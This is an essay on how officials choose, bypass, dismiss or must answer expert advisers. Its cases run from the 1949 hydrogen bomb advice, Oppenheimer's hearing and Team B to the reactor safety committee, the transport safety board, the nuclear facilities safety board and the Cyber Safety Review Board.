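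## Choosing, bypassing and removing advisers: nuclear weapons

Officials can revoke an unwelcome adviser's clearance, as the government did with Oppenheimer, but this is conspicuous and comes late. They can control advice more easily earlier, when they write the question and choose who will answer it. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, studied this kind of control in Norway, where the cabinet often appoints a temporary commission to prepare a new policy. They interviewed 11 academics and 15 civil servants with experience of commissions, then compared the interviews with records of 413 commissions from 1990 to 2017.

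Norwegian politicians influenced commissions almost entirely at the start. Ministers narrowed the terms of reference, and some chose members they expected to be sympathetic. One health official recalled instructions that made it "pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts". None of the civil servants could remember a minister interfering once a commission had started work. Open interference would have damaged the commission's credibility, which was part of the reason for appointing it. An academic who didn't depend on the minister for a living could also have complained in public.

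Civil servants also shaped commissions at the start by drafting the terms of reference and the first list of names, and they kept intervening afterwards. Secretaries do much of a commission's writing, and about half of those on a typical commission worked for the ministry that had appointed it. One academic found that the secretariat had deleted agreed passages between meetings and added new ones. The secretaries of a commission under the finance ministry were furious when its chair told them to follow the chair's instructions. Officials could present such interventions as technical help, and often they were. Most of the academics valued the secretaries' knowledge.

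The statistical evidence is less direct. About a fifth of the academics on commissions had served more than once, but only under left-leaning governments or only under centre-right ones. Ministers may have picked them for their politics or because they had done good work before. *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, a conference draft by Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), offers better evidence of political selection. They matched more than 15,000 commission members with lists of election candidates and found that a quarter had party ties. When a party entered government, its members became more likely to get a seat on a commission.

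Hesstvedt and Christensen did not measure whether any of this changed what commissions recommended, and they doubt that their findings apply to countries with more politicised civil services, such as the United States. The history of American nuclear policy shows what officials can do when sitting advisers give advice that powerful people reject.

### The 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, a process called fission. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion larger, with no known limit.

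The Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear weapons programme. Congress had given it a standing committee of nine outside experts to advise it "on scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. The other members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, both Nobel prizewinners, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. They had ample access to the secret evidence, since several of them had helped to produce it.

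The physicist Herbert York (1975) records in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the agency's question went well beyond science. It asked "whether the nation would use such a weapon" and how the weapon's military worth would compare with that of atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and senior officers. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he regretted the prospect of a large effort but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

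In its report to the agency, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more weapons material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use. The members also strongly supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion to make the fission more efficient. They thought that a determined effort to develop the Super had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Neither calculation nor laboratory experiments could show whether a design would work, so the country would have to build and explode one. None of the eight members wanted to pursue the Super as a high priority.

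The advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the Super "should never be produced". They argued that it would destroy such a large area that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built and used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. They hoped an American refusal would set an example to others.

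In a separate statement, Fermi and Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their language was stronger than the majority's, but their policy was more conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

### How Truman got different advice

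The agency would normally have decided on a new type of weapon itself, after consulting the Department of Defense. But its chairman, David Lilienthal, passed the question to Truman on 9 November in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) because the implications were so far-reaching. Three of the five commissioners, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, recommended against the Super. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to go ahead if that failed and the military agreed. The advisory committee had therefore persuaded, or at least agreed with, most of the commissioners.

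The Super's supporters bypassed the advisers. Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the idea since 1942, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, lobbied officials and members of Congress. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, backed them. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it "would be intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon.

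Two days later, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the agency could judge whether the bomb was feasible and how long it would take, but that the Defense Department should judge its military value and the State Department its diplomatic effects. By that standard, the scientists had gone beyond their expertise when they wrote about genocide and world opinion. Strauss had a point, but he also went beyond his own expertise when he told Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds and offered his opinion on how to use it against an invading army. The Joint Chiefs did the same when they ruled that military considerations outweighed moral objections, because nobody could answer the question from their own expertise alone.

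Strauss also quoted the scientists' earlier advice to argue against them. In 1945 a panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended studying fusion weapons a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the leading scientists changed sides at least once. Oppenheimer and Conant had supported work on the Super, with some doubts, from early 1947 until September 1949. They had reasons to reconsider once supporters proposed a crash programme, but changing their minds made them easier to dismiss.

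Truman referred the question of the hydrogen bomb to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. They met with him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. That day he announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

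Truman broke no rule by bypassing the committee, because he could consult whomever he liked. Secrecy also kept the committee from appealing to anyone else. Its members had wanted the government to declassify enough to show the public how destructive the weapon would be, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep every decision about it at the highest level of secrecy. The public learned of Truman's decision in 1950, but the government did not declassify most of the committee's report until 1974.

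### Whether Truman was right

The best argument for Truman's decision is that the Soviet Union was already working on the same weapon. Both countries had studied it for years and started high-priority programmes between late 1949 and early 1950. The committee's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would succeed within a decade, but the Soviet Union tested a true superbomb in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on. Truman also had to consider how allies and voters would react if only the Soviet Union had a superbomb.

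Some of the committee's fears also proved exaggerated. On 9 November the agency's commissioners told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. By the time Strauss wrote, further studies had raised the number to many hundreds.

York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that Truman could have followed the advice at little risk even if the Soviet Union had ignored his example. He assumed that the United States would have continued with the booster and with larger atomic bombs. After detecting a Soviet test in August 1953 that drew part of its energy from fusion, the United States would have started its own crash programme, with much better computers than it had in 1950.

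| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

York argued that a few months' difference in the first test would have mattered little, because building a stock of weapons takes years and the United States could produce them faster. The United States had also tested an atomic bomb in November 1952 that was equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT, roughly as powerful as the Soviet device of 1953.

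York's most probable case is weaker. He thought the Soviet program would have been delayed without the American test of 1952, because the test showed that a much better design existed and its fallout may have contained clues. Soviet designers later denied that they had learned anything useful from the fallout. York put the chance that restraint would have led to a treaty at much less than even, but he thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk, and nobody can test whether the risk would have been small.

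The technical forecasts of 1949 held up better than the political ones. In January 1950 nobody had a workable design. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial idea in 1951, and the first device exploded in 1952 with a force of about ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT). This was within the five years the committee had forecast, which contradicts some critics' later claim that its members understated the weapon's prospects because they disliked it.

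### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer remained chairman until his term ended in 1952 and then became a consultant to the agency. In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. Strauss, who had become the agency's chairman that summer, told Oppenheimer in December that the agency was suspending his clearance. Oppenheimer refused to resign and asked for a hearing.

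Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his communist friends and relatives and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it. A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. The agency's lawyer used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI had also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with them and passed reports to Strauss.

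The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to doubt whether to use him again. On 29 June the agency's commissioners agreed four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The commissioners in the majority cited defects of character and his associations rather than his advice about the bomb.

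Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers, and an agency that handles nuclear secrets can reasonably take such a lie seriously. But officials already knew about it when they confirmed his clearance in 1947. Rabi told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period", and the agency could have let the clearance lapse, since it was due to expire the day after the final vote.

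In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules in the hearing. Unlike David Nutt, who had criticised policy in public before a British minister dismissed him in 2009, Oppenheimer had given his advice on the hydrogen bomb in secret, to the officials who had asked for it. A scientist who followed the case could conclude that an honest answer to a classified question might later be used as evidence of disloyalty.

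### Team B

Officials who dislike expert advice can also ask a second group of experts. In the 1970s the CIA led the work on annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Critics thought the estimates were too optimistic, with some reason, since 1960s estimates of future Soviet missile numbers had repeatedly been too low. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed letting a rival team examine the same secret evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted this in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in 1976.

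The exercise had three outside panels. The two on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy dealt with fairly narrow technical subjects and caused less dispute. The third, on Soviet aims, became famous as "Team B". Its chairman was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and its report stated that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the official one.

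Team B argued that the CIA's analysts counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Team B thought those leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were seeking superiority. Its criticism of the analysts' assumptions was reasonable. Documents that became available after the Cold War show that Soviet commanders did plan for large-scale use of nuclear weapons in Europe, but these plans do not prove that they expected to win.

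Team B's specific claims were less accurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The panel also looked for signs that the Soviet navy could find American submarines without using sound. It found none, but treated the lack of evidence as a possible sign that such a system was already operating in secret, which made the claim impossible to refute. In 1989 a CIA review found that even the official estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, which Team B had called complacent, had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise.

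In a 1978 review of the exercise, the Senate Intelligence Committee saw value in competing analyses but objected that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of expert opinion. By then newspapers had reported the panel's conclusions. The official estimate for 1976 was gloomier than its predecessors, though the official analysts may have been moving that way already. Team B had considerable influence even though the panel's most testable predictions failed. Several participants later took posts in the Reagan administration, including Pipes, who joined the staff of the National Security Council.

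### Advice on ending nuclear tests

Scientists had more constructive influence on nuclear testing. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower brought a group of government science advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became Eisenhower's science adviser and the committee's chairman.

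Eisenhower was interested in a test ban but had heard mainly from opponents of one. In June 1957, Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to the White House to argue that further tests would produce weapons with much less fallout. Killian gave the President a way to check such claims. In March 1958, the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (1958) sent him a report on whether the United States could monitor a ban. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the group, whose members came from the Science Advisory Committee, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. All of them agreed to the report. They thought a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests, though small underground explosions would be difficult to detect.

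The Science Advisory Committee then advised that a test ban would be in the country's interest. Eisenhower told Killian in April that Teller and Lawrence's arguments for continued testing had never fully convinced him, and he proposed technical talks with the Soviet Union. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a monitoring system. By the end of the year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing.

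Data from American underground tests in late 1958 suggested that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. Governments then argued for years about how many inspections each side should allow, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowing them underground. The technical advice therefore helped determine what the treaty covered, but the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout did more to persuade leaders to sign it.

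A similar question came up in 1995, when President Bill Clinton was negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Pentagon wanted to keep the option of small tests, of up to about 500 tons of TNT equivalent, to check ageing weapons. The Energy Department put the question to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have studied classified problems for the government since 1960. The Stanford physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and his co-authors included veteran bomb designers.

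The JASON group concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons without the small tests. It said the tests would provide useful information about ageing only if they continued indefinitely, which would defeat the purpose of a permanent ban. The group published a summary at the beginning of August. Clinton accepted the advice and announced on 11 August that he would seek a "zero-yield" treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of any size. He also promised money for maintaining the weapons without tests, and reserved the right to withdraw from the treaty if that failed. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

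Eisenhower and Clinton both wanted a test ban if they could defend it, and both asked questions that scientists could investigate, such as whether instruments could detect an explosion or what a small test would reveal. Their advisers had security clearances and enough experience with weapons that opponents could not easily call them naive. The 1949 committee had the same kind of access, but much of its advice concerned morality and Soviet behaviour, and Truman doubted that he could risk accepting it.

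Both presidents were already sympathetic, so it is hard to know how much the advisers changed the presidents' minds. The advisers probably mattered most by weakening the opposition. Before 1958 Eisenhower had few experts of his own to counter Teller, and in 1995 officials who favoured a zero-yield treaty could cite bomb designers when the Pentagon asked for small tests.

JASON also chooses its own members, which protects it from the kind of selection that produced Team B. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, then its main sponsor, wanted it to admit members the agency had picked. JASON refused and the agency ended its contract, but another Pentagon office took over the funding. A group with only one possible sponsor would have found it harder to refuse.

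### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

The Science Advisory Committee depended on the President's confidence, which it lost under Richard Nixon. In 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Several current and former committee members told Congress that it would not work well, and Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote.

The government was also paying companies to develop a supersonic airliner. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, chaired a panel that advised against the project in 1969. The White House kept the report confidential and continued to ask for money. Garwin then testified to Congress against the airliner, saying that he spoke as a private citizen and used only public information. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, and the White House released the report that August, after a lawsuit.

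Nixon had reason to complain that he could not speak frankly to advisers who might help his opponents in Congress. Garwin's defenders answered that he had to keep confidential what he learned from the President, but could still speak publicly about an aircraft on which taxpayers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House could have avoided part of the quarrel by publishing the report, since members of Congress would then have had less need to hear from Garwin, who chaired the review.

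After his re-election in 1972, Nixon asked for resignations across the government, accepted those of the committee's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced that he would also abolish the White House science office. He said he wanted a smaller White House staff, but many of the scientists thought the reason was their opposition to Safeguard and the airliner. No law required him to keep the committee or explain why he ended it. Congress had established the privacy board by law, so when President Trump dismissed three of its members in 2025, two of them could go to court. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by law, but let the President decide how much to consult it.

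## Duties to consult, publish and reply: reactor safety, accident investigation and cyber incidents

Congress has protected some other advisers better than the White House science office by making their advice awkward to ignore, though not binding. A law can require officials to consult experts before deciding, as British ministers must on drug policy, and to publish the experts' advice. It can also require officials to answer each recommendation, usually in public and by a deadline. The experts can then keep a public list of recommendations that officials have not carried out.

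Congress introduced compulsory consultation and publication for nuclear reactors in 1957, after a dispute over a plant near Detroit.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a company led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The government had run a small experimental breeder in Idaho since 1951, and part of its core had melted during a test in November 1955.

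The Atomic Energy Commission, still under Lewis Strauss, had to decide whether to allow construction. The agency was responsible for both encouraging companies to build reactors and protecting the public from them. It consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time group of outside scientists and engineers. No statute mentioned the committee, and the agency treated its reports as internal papers.

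*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) uses the agency's own records to describe what followed. On 6 June 1956 the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public, though it did not claim that the reactor was unsafe. It wanted experiments to show why the Idaho core had become unstable and whether the Fermi building could contain a meltdown. It also wanted the agency to speed up work on a larger test reactor, because nobody had run anything close to the Fermi design. Even with this work, the committee could not say whether the answers would arrive before the plant was due to open.

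The members agreed on this wording but differed over how much the experiments would settle. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95 per cent and that of some colleagues as low as 50. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and let the agency's commissioners decide what risk was worth taking. That division of labour is sensible, but people outside the agency could judge the commissioners' choice only if they knew what the advisers had told them.

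The advisers' conclusions became public almost by accident. On 28 June Strauss was defending the slow progress of private reactors before a House subcommittee when he mentioned that he would attend the groundbreaking at the Fermi site on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions aloud to the subcommittee, mainly to argue for a bigger research budget. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee that oversaw the agency, about them. When Anderson asked for the advisers' letter, the agency sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and his staff returned it. The agency refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, who had also asked for it.

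Officials argued that advisers would write less candidly if their advice were published, and that outsiders would misread a single letter from a long technical negotiation. These arguments had some merit. The company had promised to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted, and the agency's staff had prepared an answer to each of its concerns. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told his colleagues afterwards that he did not think the agency had gone against their advice.

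The commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray opposed, and issued it on 4 August. The company would have to resolve the safety questions before it could run the reactor. Trade unions challenged the permit in court and won on appeal, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the agency. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side when the agency came to judge safety.

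### The 1957 law

Anderson ordered a study of how the agency licensed reactors. He was considering compulsory public hearings, publication of the committee's reports, and a separate regulatory agency. The agency opposed all three, but while the study was under way it released the Fermi letter, in October 1956, and in December it began publishing its staff's analysis of each new application. Harold Vance, a commissioner who had voted for the permit, had come to think that secrecy left the public with only the agency's word that reactors were safe.

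Anderson also had a bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from a reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to bear the rest. According to Mazuzan and Walker, a study that the agency commissioned from Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident it considered might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The laboratory's researchers thought such an accident extremely unlikely but could not say how unlikely. Congress put Anderson's changes to licensing into the same law that provided government cover, the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, so the industry could not easily get the cover without the licensing changes.

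The Act turned the committee into a statutory body and required it to review every application for a power reactor. The committee's reports had to go into the public record, except for classified information, and the agency had to hold a public hearing on each application. The agency did not have to follow the committee's advice or even answer it in writing. But if the commissioners approved a reactor despite the committee's doubts, people living nearby could now read those doubts. The U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* still provides for up to 15 members, whom the agency appoints for four-year terms.

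Congress left promotion and regulation in one agency until 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over licensing.

The Fermi reactor started up in August 1963. On 5 October 1966 a zirconium sheet came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The sheet was part of a structure meant to keep melted fuel from collecting into a dangerous mass. Operators shut the reactor down, and no radioactive material escaped from the containment building. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) reviewed the plans to restart it. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

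The accident only partly vindicated the advisers of 1956, because neither of their main worries, an unstable core and a breached building, caused harm. Brooks had come closer to the problem in separate comments than the advisers had in their official letter. He wrote that new reactors always produced surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype was the best way to find them.

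In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the minimum that the law requires. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, that minimum is reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The committee therefore lost much of its freedom to choose subjects, but ending its reviews of new reactors would take a new law. The committee wrote in 2026 that it had nine members and that three terms would end in mid-2027. One of the three, its only specialist in advanced reactor fuels, does not want to be reappointed. The law sets no minimum number of members, so the committee could lose the people it needs to carry out its remaining duties.

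### Three boards that investigate failures

Three other American boards illustrate the effect of Congress requiring both publication and a reply to recommendations, or requiring neither. None can order anyone to adopt its recommendations.

| | National Transportation Safety Board | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute; fully independent since 1975 | Statute of 1988 | Executive order of 2021 |
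| Investigative powers | Can examine wreckage, order tests and issue subpoenas | Has access to sites, staff and records, and can issue subpoenas | Relied on voluntary cooperation |
| Reply duty | The transportation secretary must answer within 90 days | The energy secretary must answer within 45 days, then plan how to carry out whatever the department accepts | None for companies |
| Public record | Reports, recommendations, replies and progress | Recommendations and replies, unless classified | Reports |
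| Results | About 82 per cent of recommendations accepted by 2008, on its own count | The department usually accepted formal recommendations; the board lost its quorum in 2025 | Three published reports; all members dismissed in January 2025 |

### The transport board's recommendations

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The board looks for the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, mostly to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but also to airlines, manufacturers and states. It has made more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967.

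The reply duty covers recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The secretary must tell the board within 90 days whether the department will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for what it will do and reasons for what it won't. Airlines and manufacturers have no such duty, though the board asks them to reply too. The board grades each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board follows every recommendation until it can be closed, usually after several years, and lists them all in a public database.

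The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate of 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008. The rate never changed by more than half a percentage point from one year to the next, which suggests that it is cumulative rather than calculated separately for each year. The board also decides what counts as acceptable, and it can raise the rate by accepting an alternative to what it recommended.

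Journalists have found less agreement in some areas. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* reports that the board made 1,396 recommendations to the FAA over about 25 years and closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them after another crash. The Federal Railroad Administration did much worse, acting on only five of 81 recommendations, according to a count reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

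The best-known delay in adopting a recommendation concerned automatic braking for trains, which took half a century. In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people, and the following year the board called for a system that would stop a train if its driver made a mistake. Railways and their regulator objected to the cost for decades. In September 2008 a driver who had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Within weeks Congress passed a law requiring the system, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

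The regulator's objection had some basis. When it wrote the rules that Congress had ordered, it estimated that the system would cost about twenty times as much as it would save by preventing accidents. Regulators usually have to weigh costs against benefits before issuing a rule, but the board doesn't have to do so before recommending a change, so it can recommend one that would save a few lives at enormous expense. Regulators may therefore have had good reasons for refusing some of its recommendations.

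Bodies that have no duty to reply can also cause delays. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board published 75 findings and 50 recommendations. WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps. Six months is a short time by the board's usual standards, but she directed much of her criticism at Congress, which had gone into its August recess without agreeing on a final bill and has no legal duty to answer the board.

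### Access to nuclear weapons sites

The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons plants and also regulates their safety. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The Senate confirms the board's five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board has its own technical staff and keeps inspectors at the main sites.

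When the board makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary must accept or reject it in a published reply. The secretary can still refuse if the board repeats its advice. For many years secretaries accepted every formal recommendation, occasionally with conditions. In 2019 the department rejected one about protecting workers from tritium, a radioactive gas, at its Savannah River site in South Carolina, arguing that work already under way was enough.

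The department tried another approach in May 2018, when it issued Order 140.1 on how its staff should deal with the board. The order defined the board's job as protecting people outside the sites' fences, which excluded workers and many less dangerous buildings. It also let officials withhold documents about decisions they were still discussing. The department presented the order as an update to an old manual. The board objected that its statute contained no such limits and held public hearings. New Mexico's senators asked the department to suspend the order.

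Congress settled the dispute in the defence act for 2020, passed in December 2019. The act guaranteed the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites, people and information it needed, and made clear that its mission included workers' safety. The department revised its order in June 2020. This was a clear success for the board, but it came from Congress and the wording of the board's statute. The duty to reply would not have helped much, because the board needs access to find the problems its recommendations address.

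The same act stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). By August 2025 only two of the board's five seats were filled, one short of a quorum. Shetty reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025) that the acting chairman's term ended on 18 October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member.

The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations in January 2026, after a year without a quorum, unless the President and the Senate filled the seats. It could still give informal advice, but the secretary would not have to accept or reject that advice in public. The secretary had always been free to reject formal recommendations, but had to respond to them publicly. Exchange Monitor reports that the outgoing chairman gave senior officials on the board's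 staff the authority to require reports from the department. The staff also continued their inspections, including at the plutonium facility in Los Alamos.

### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, modeling it partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. Its part-time members were senior officials and experts from companies. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security and could not force companies to hand over evidence. In 2023 the department asked Congress to put the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the Russian hacking campaign that used software from the company SolarWinds. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used free software, and it never published a report on SolarWinds.

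Its most important report concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained one of the company's digital signing keys, which let them impersonate its customers. They read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The board reported in April 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Hacker News (2025) summarised the report as blaming a "cascade" of avoidable errors.

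The inquiry succeeded partly because Microsoft cooperated. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation for the theft of the key, but later found no evidence for it. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to. A less cooperative company could have declined to answer. Critics also worried that members would investigate their employers' competitors or customers. The board's deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review. This dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also removed one of the few people who understood a similar business.

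Microsoft had no duty to respond to the report, but it did so quickly. In May 2024 its chief executive told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company linked part of senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. The report was not the only reason for these steps. Microsoft had already announced a security programme in November 2023, and it had to reassure the federal government, which was both a victim of the attack and a major customer.

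The board's lack of a statute mattered more when the administration changed. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed everyone serving on the department's advisory committees, including the board's members. He gave the reason in a memo as "eliminating the misuse of resources". Dismissed members could reapply. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had reached at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

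A letter to the new secretary, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), accepted that every president has the right to choose advisers but objected that the department had dismissed its advisers without replacements ready. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by a computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's committees, predicted that new members would tell officials what they wanted to hear. In March the department went further and abolished several committees (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, 2025).

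Statutes do not protect members completely either. The law lets the President remove a member of the transport board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. But the statute gave Brown grounds to argue that his dismissal was illegal, and the board continued to investigate accidents without him.

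### Whether reply duties change decisions

Officials must reply to the transport board's recommendations and they accept most of them, but they might do so even without a duty to reply. The board has investigators who reach a crash within hours, the power to demand evidence, and a public that wants to know why people died. Its recommendations are also often narrow and technical, such as inspecting a particular part.

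The contrast between aviation and railways is the best evidence against a strong effect from the duty to reply. Both regulators belong to the Department of Transportation, so the same 90-day rule applies when the board advises them. Yet the FAA seems to have satisfied the board far more often than the railway regulator. The two counts cover different periods and may treat unfinished work differently, but those differences probably can't explain such a large gap. Something else must matter more, perhaps the cost of the changes, the strength of the industry's opposition or how much passengers fear a particular kind of accident. The board's overall rate also includes recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and states, which have no legal duty to reply.

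A better test would compare an agency's record before and after a deadline took effect. This is not possible for the transport board, because Congress imposed the duty in 1974 and the board's published figures begin in 1988.

Reply duties may still have a smaller effect that acceptance rates would not measure. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff answered the safeguards committee point by point, but in an internal paper. If the agency had been required to publish that paper with the committee's letter, engineers elsewhere could have judged the answers before construction began. After an accident, legislators can also use a written refusal to show that officials knew about a danger and what reasons they gave for not acting. The long record on automatic braking probably helped Congress act within weeks of the Chatsworth crash, because nobody had to work out what to ask for.

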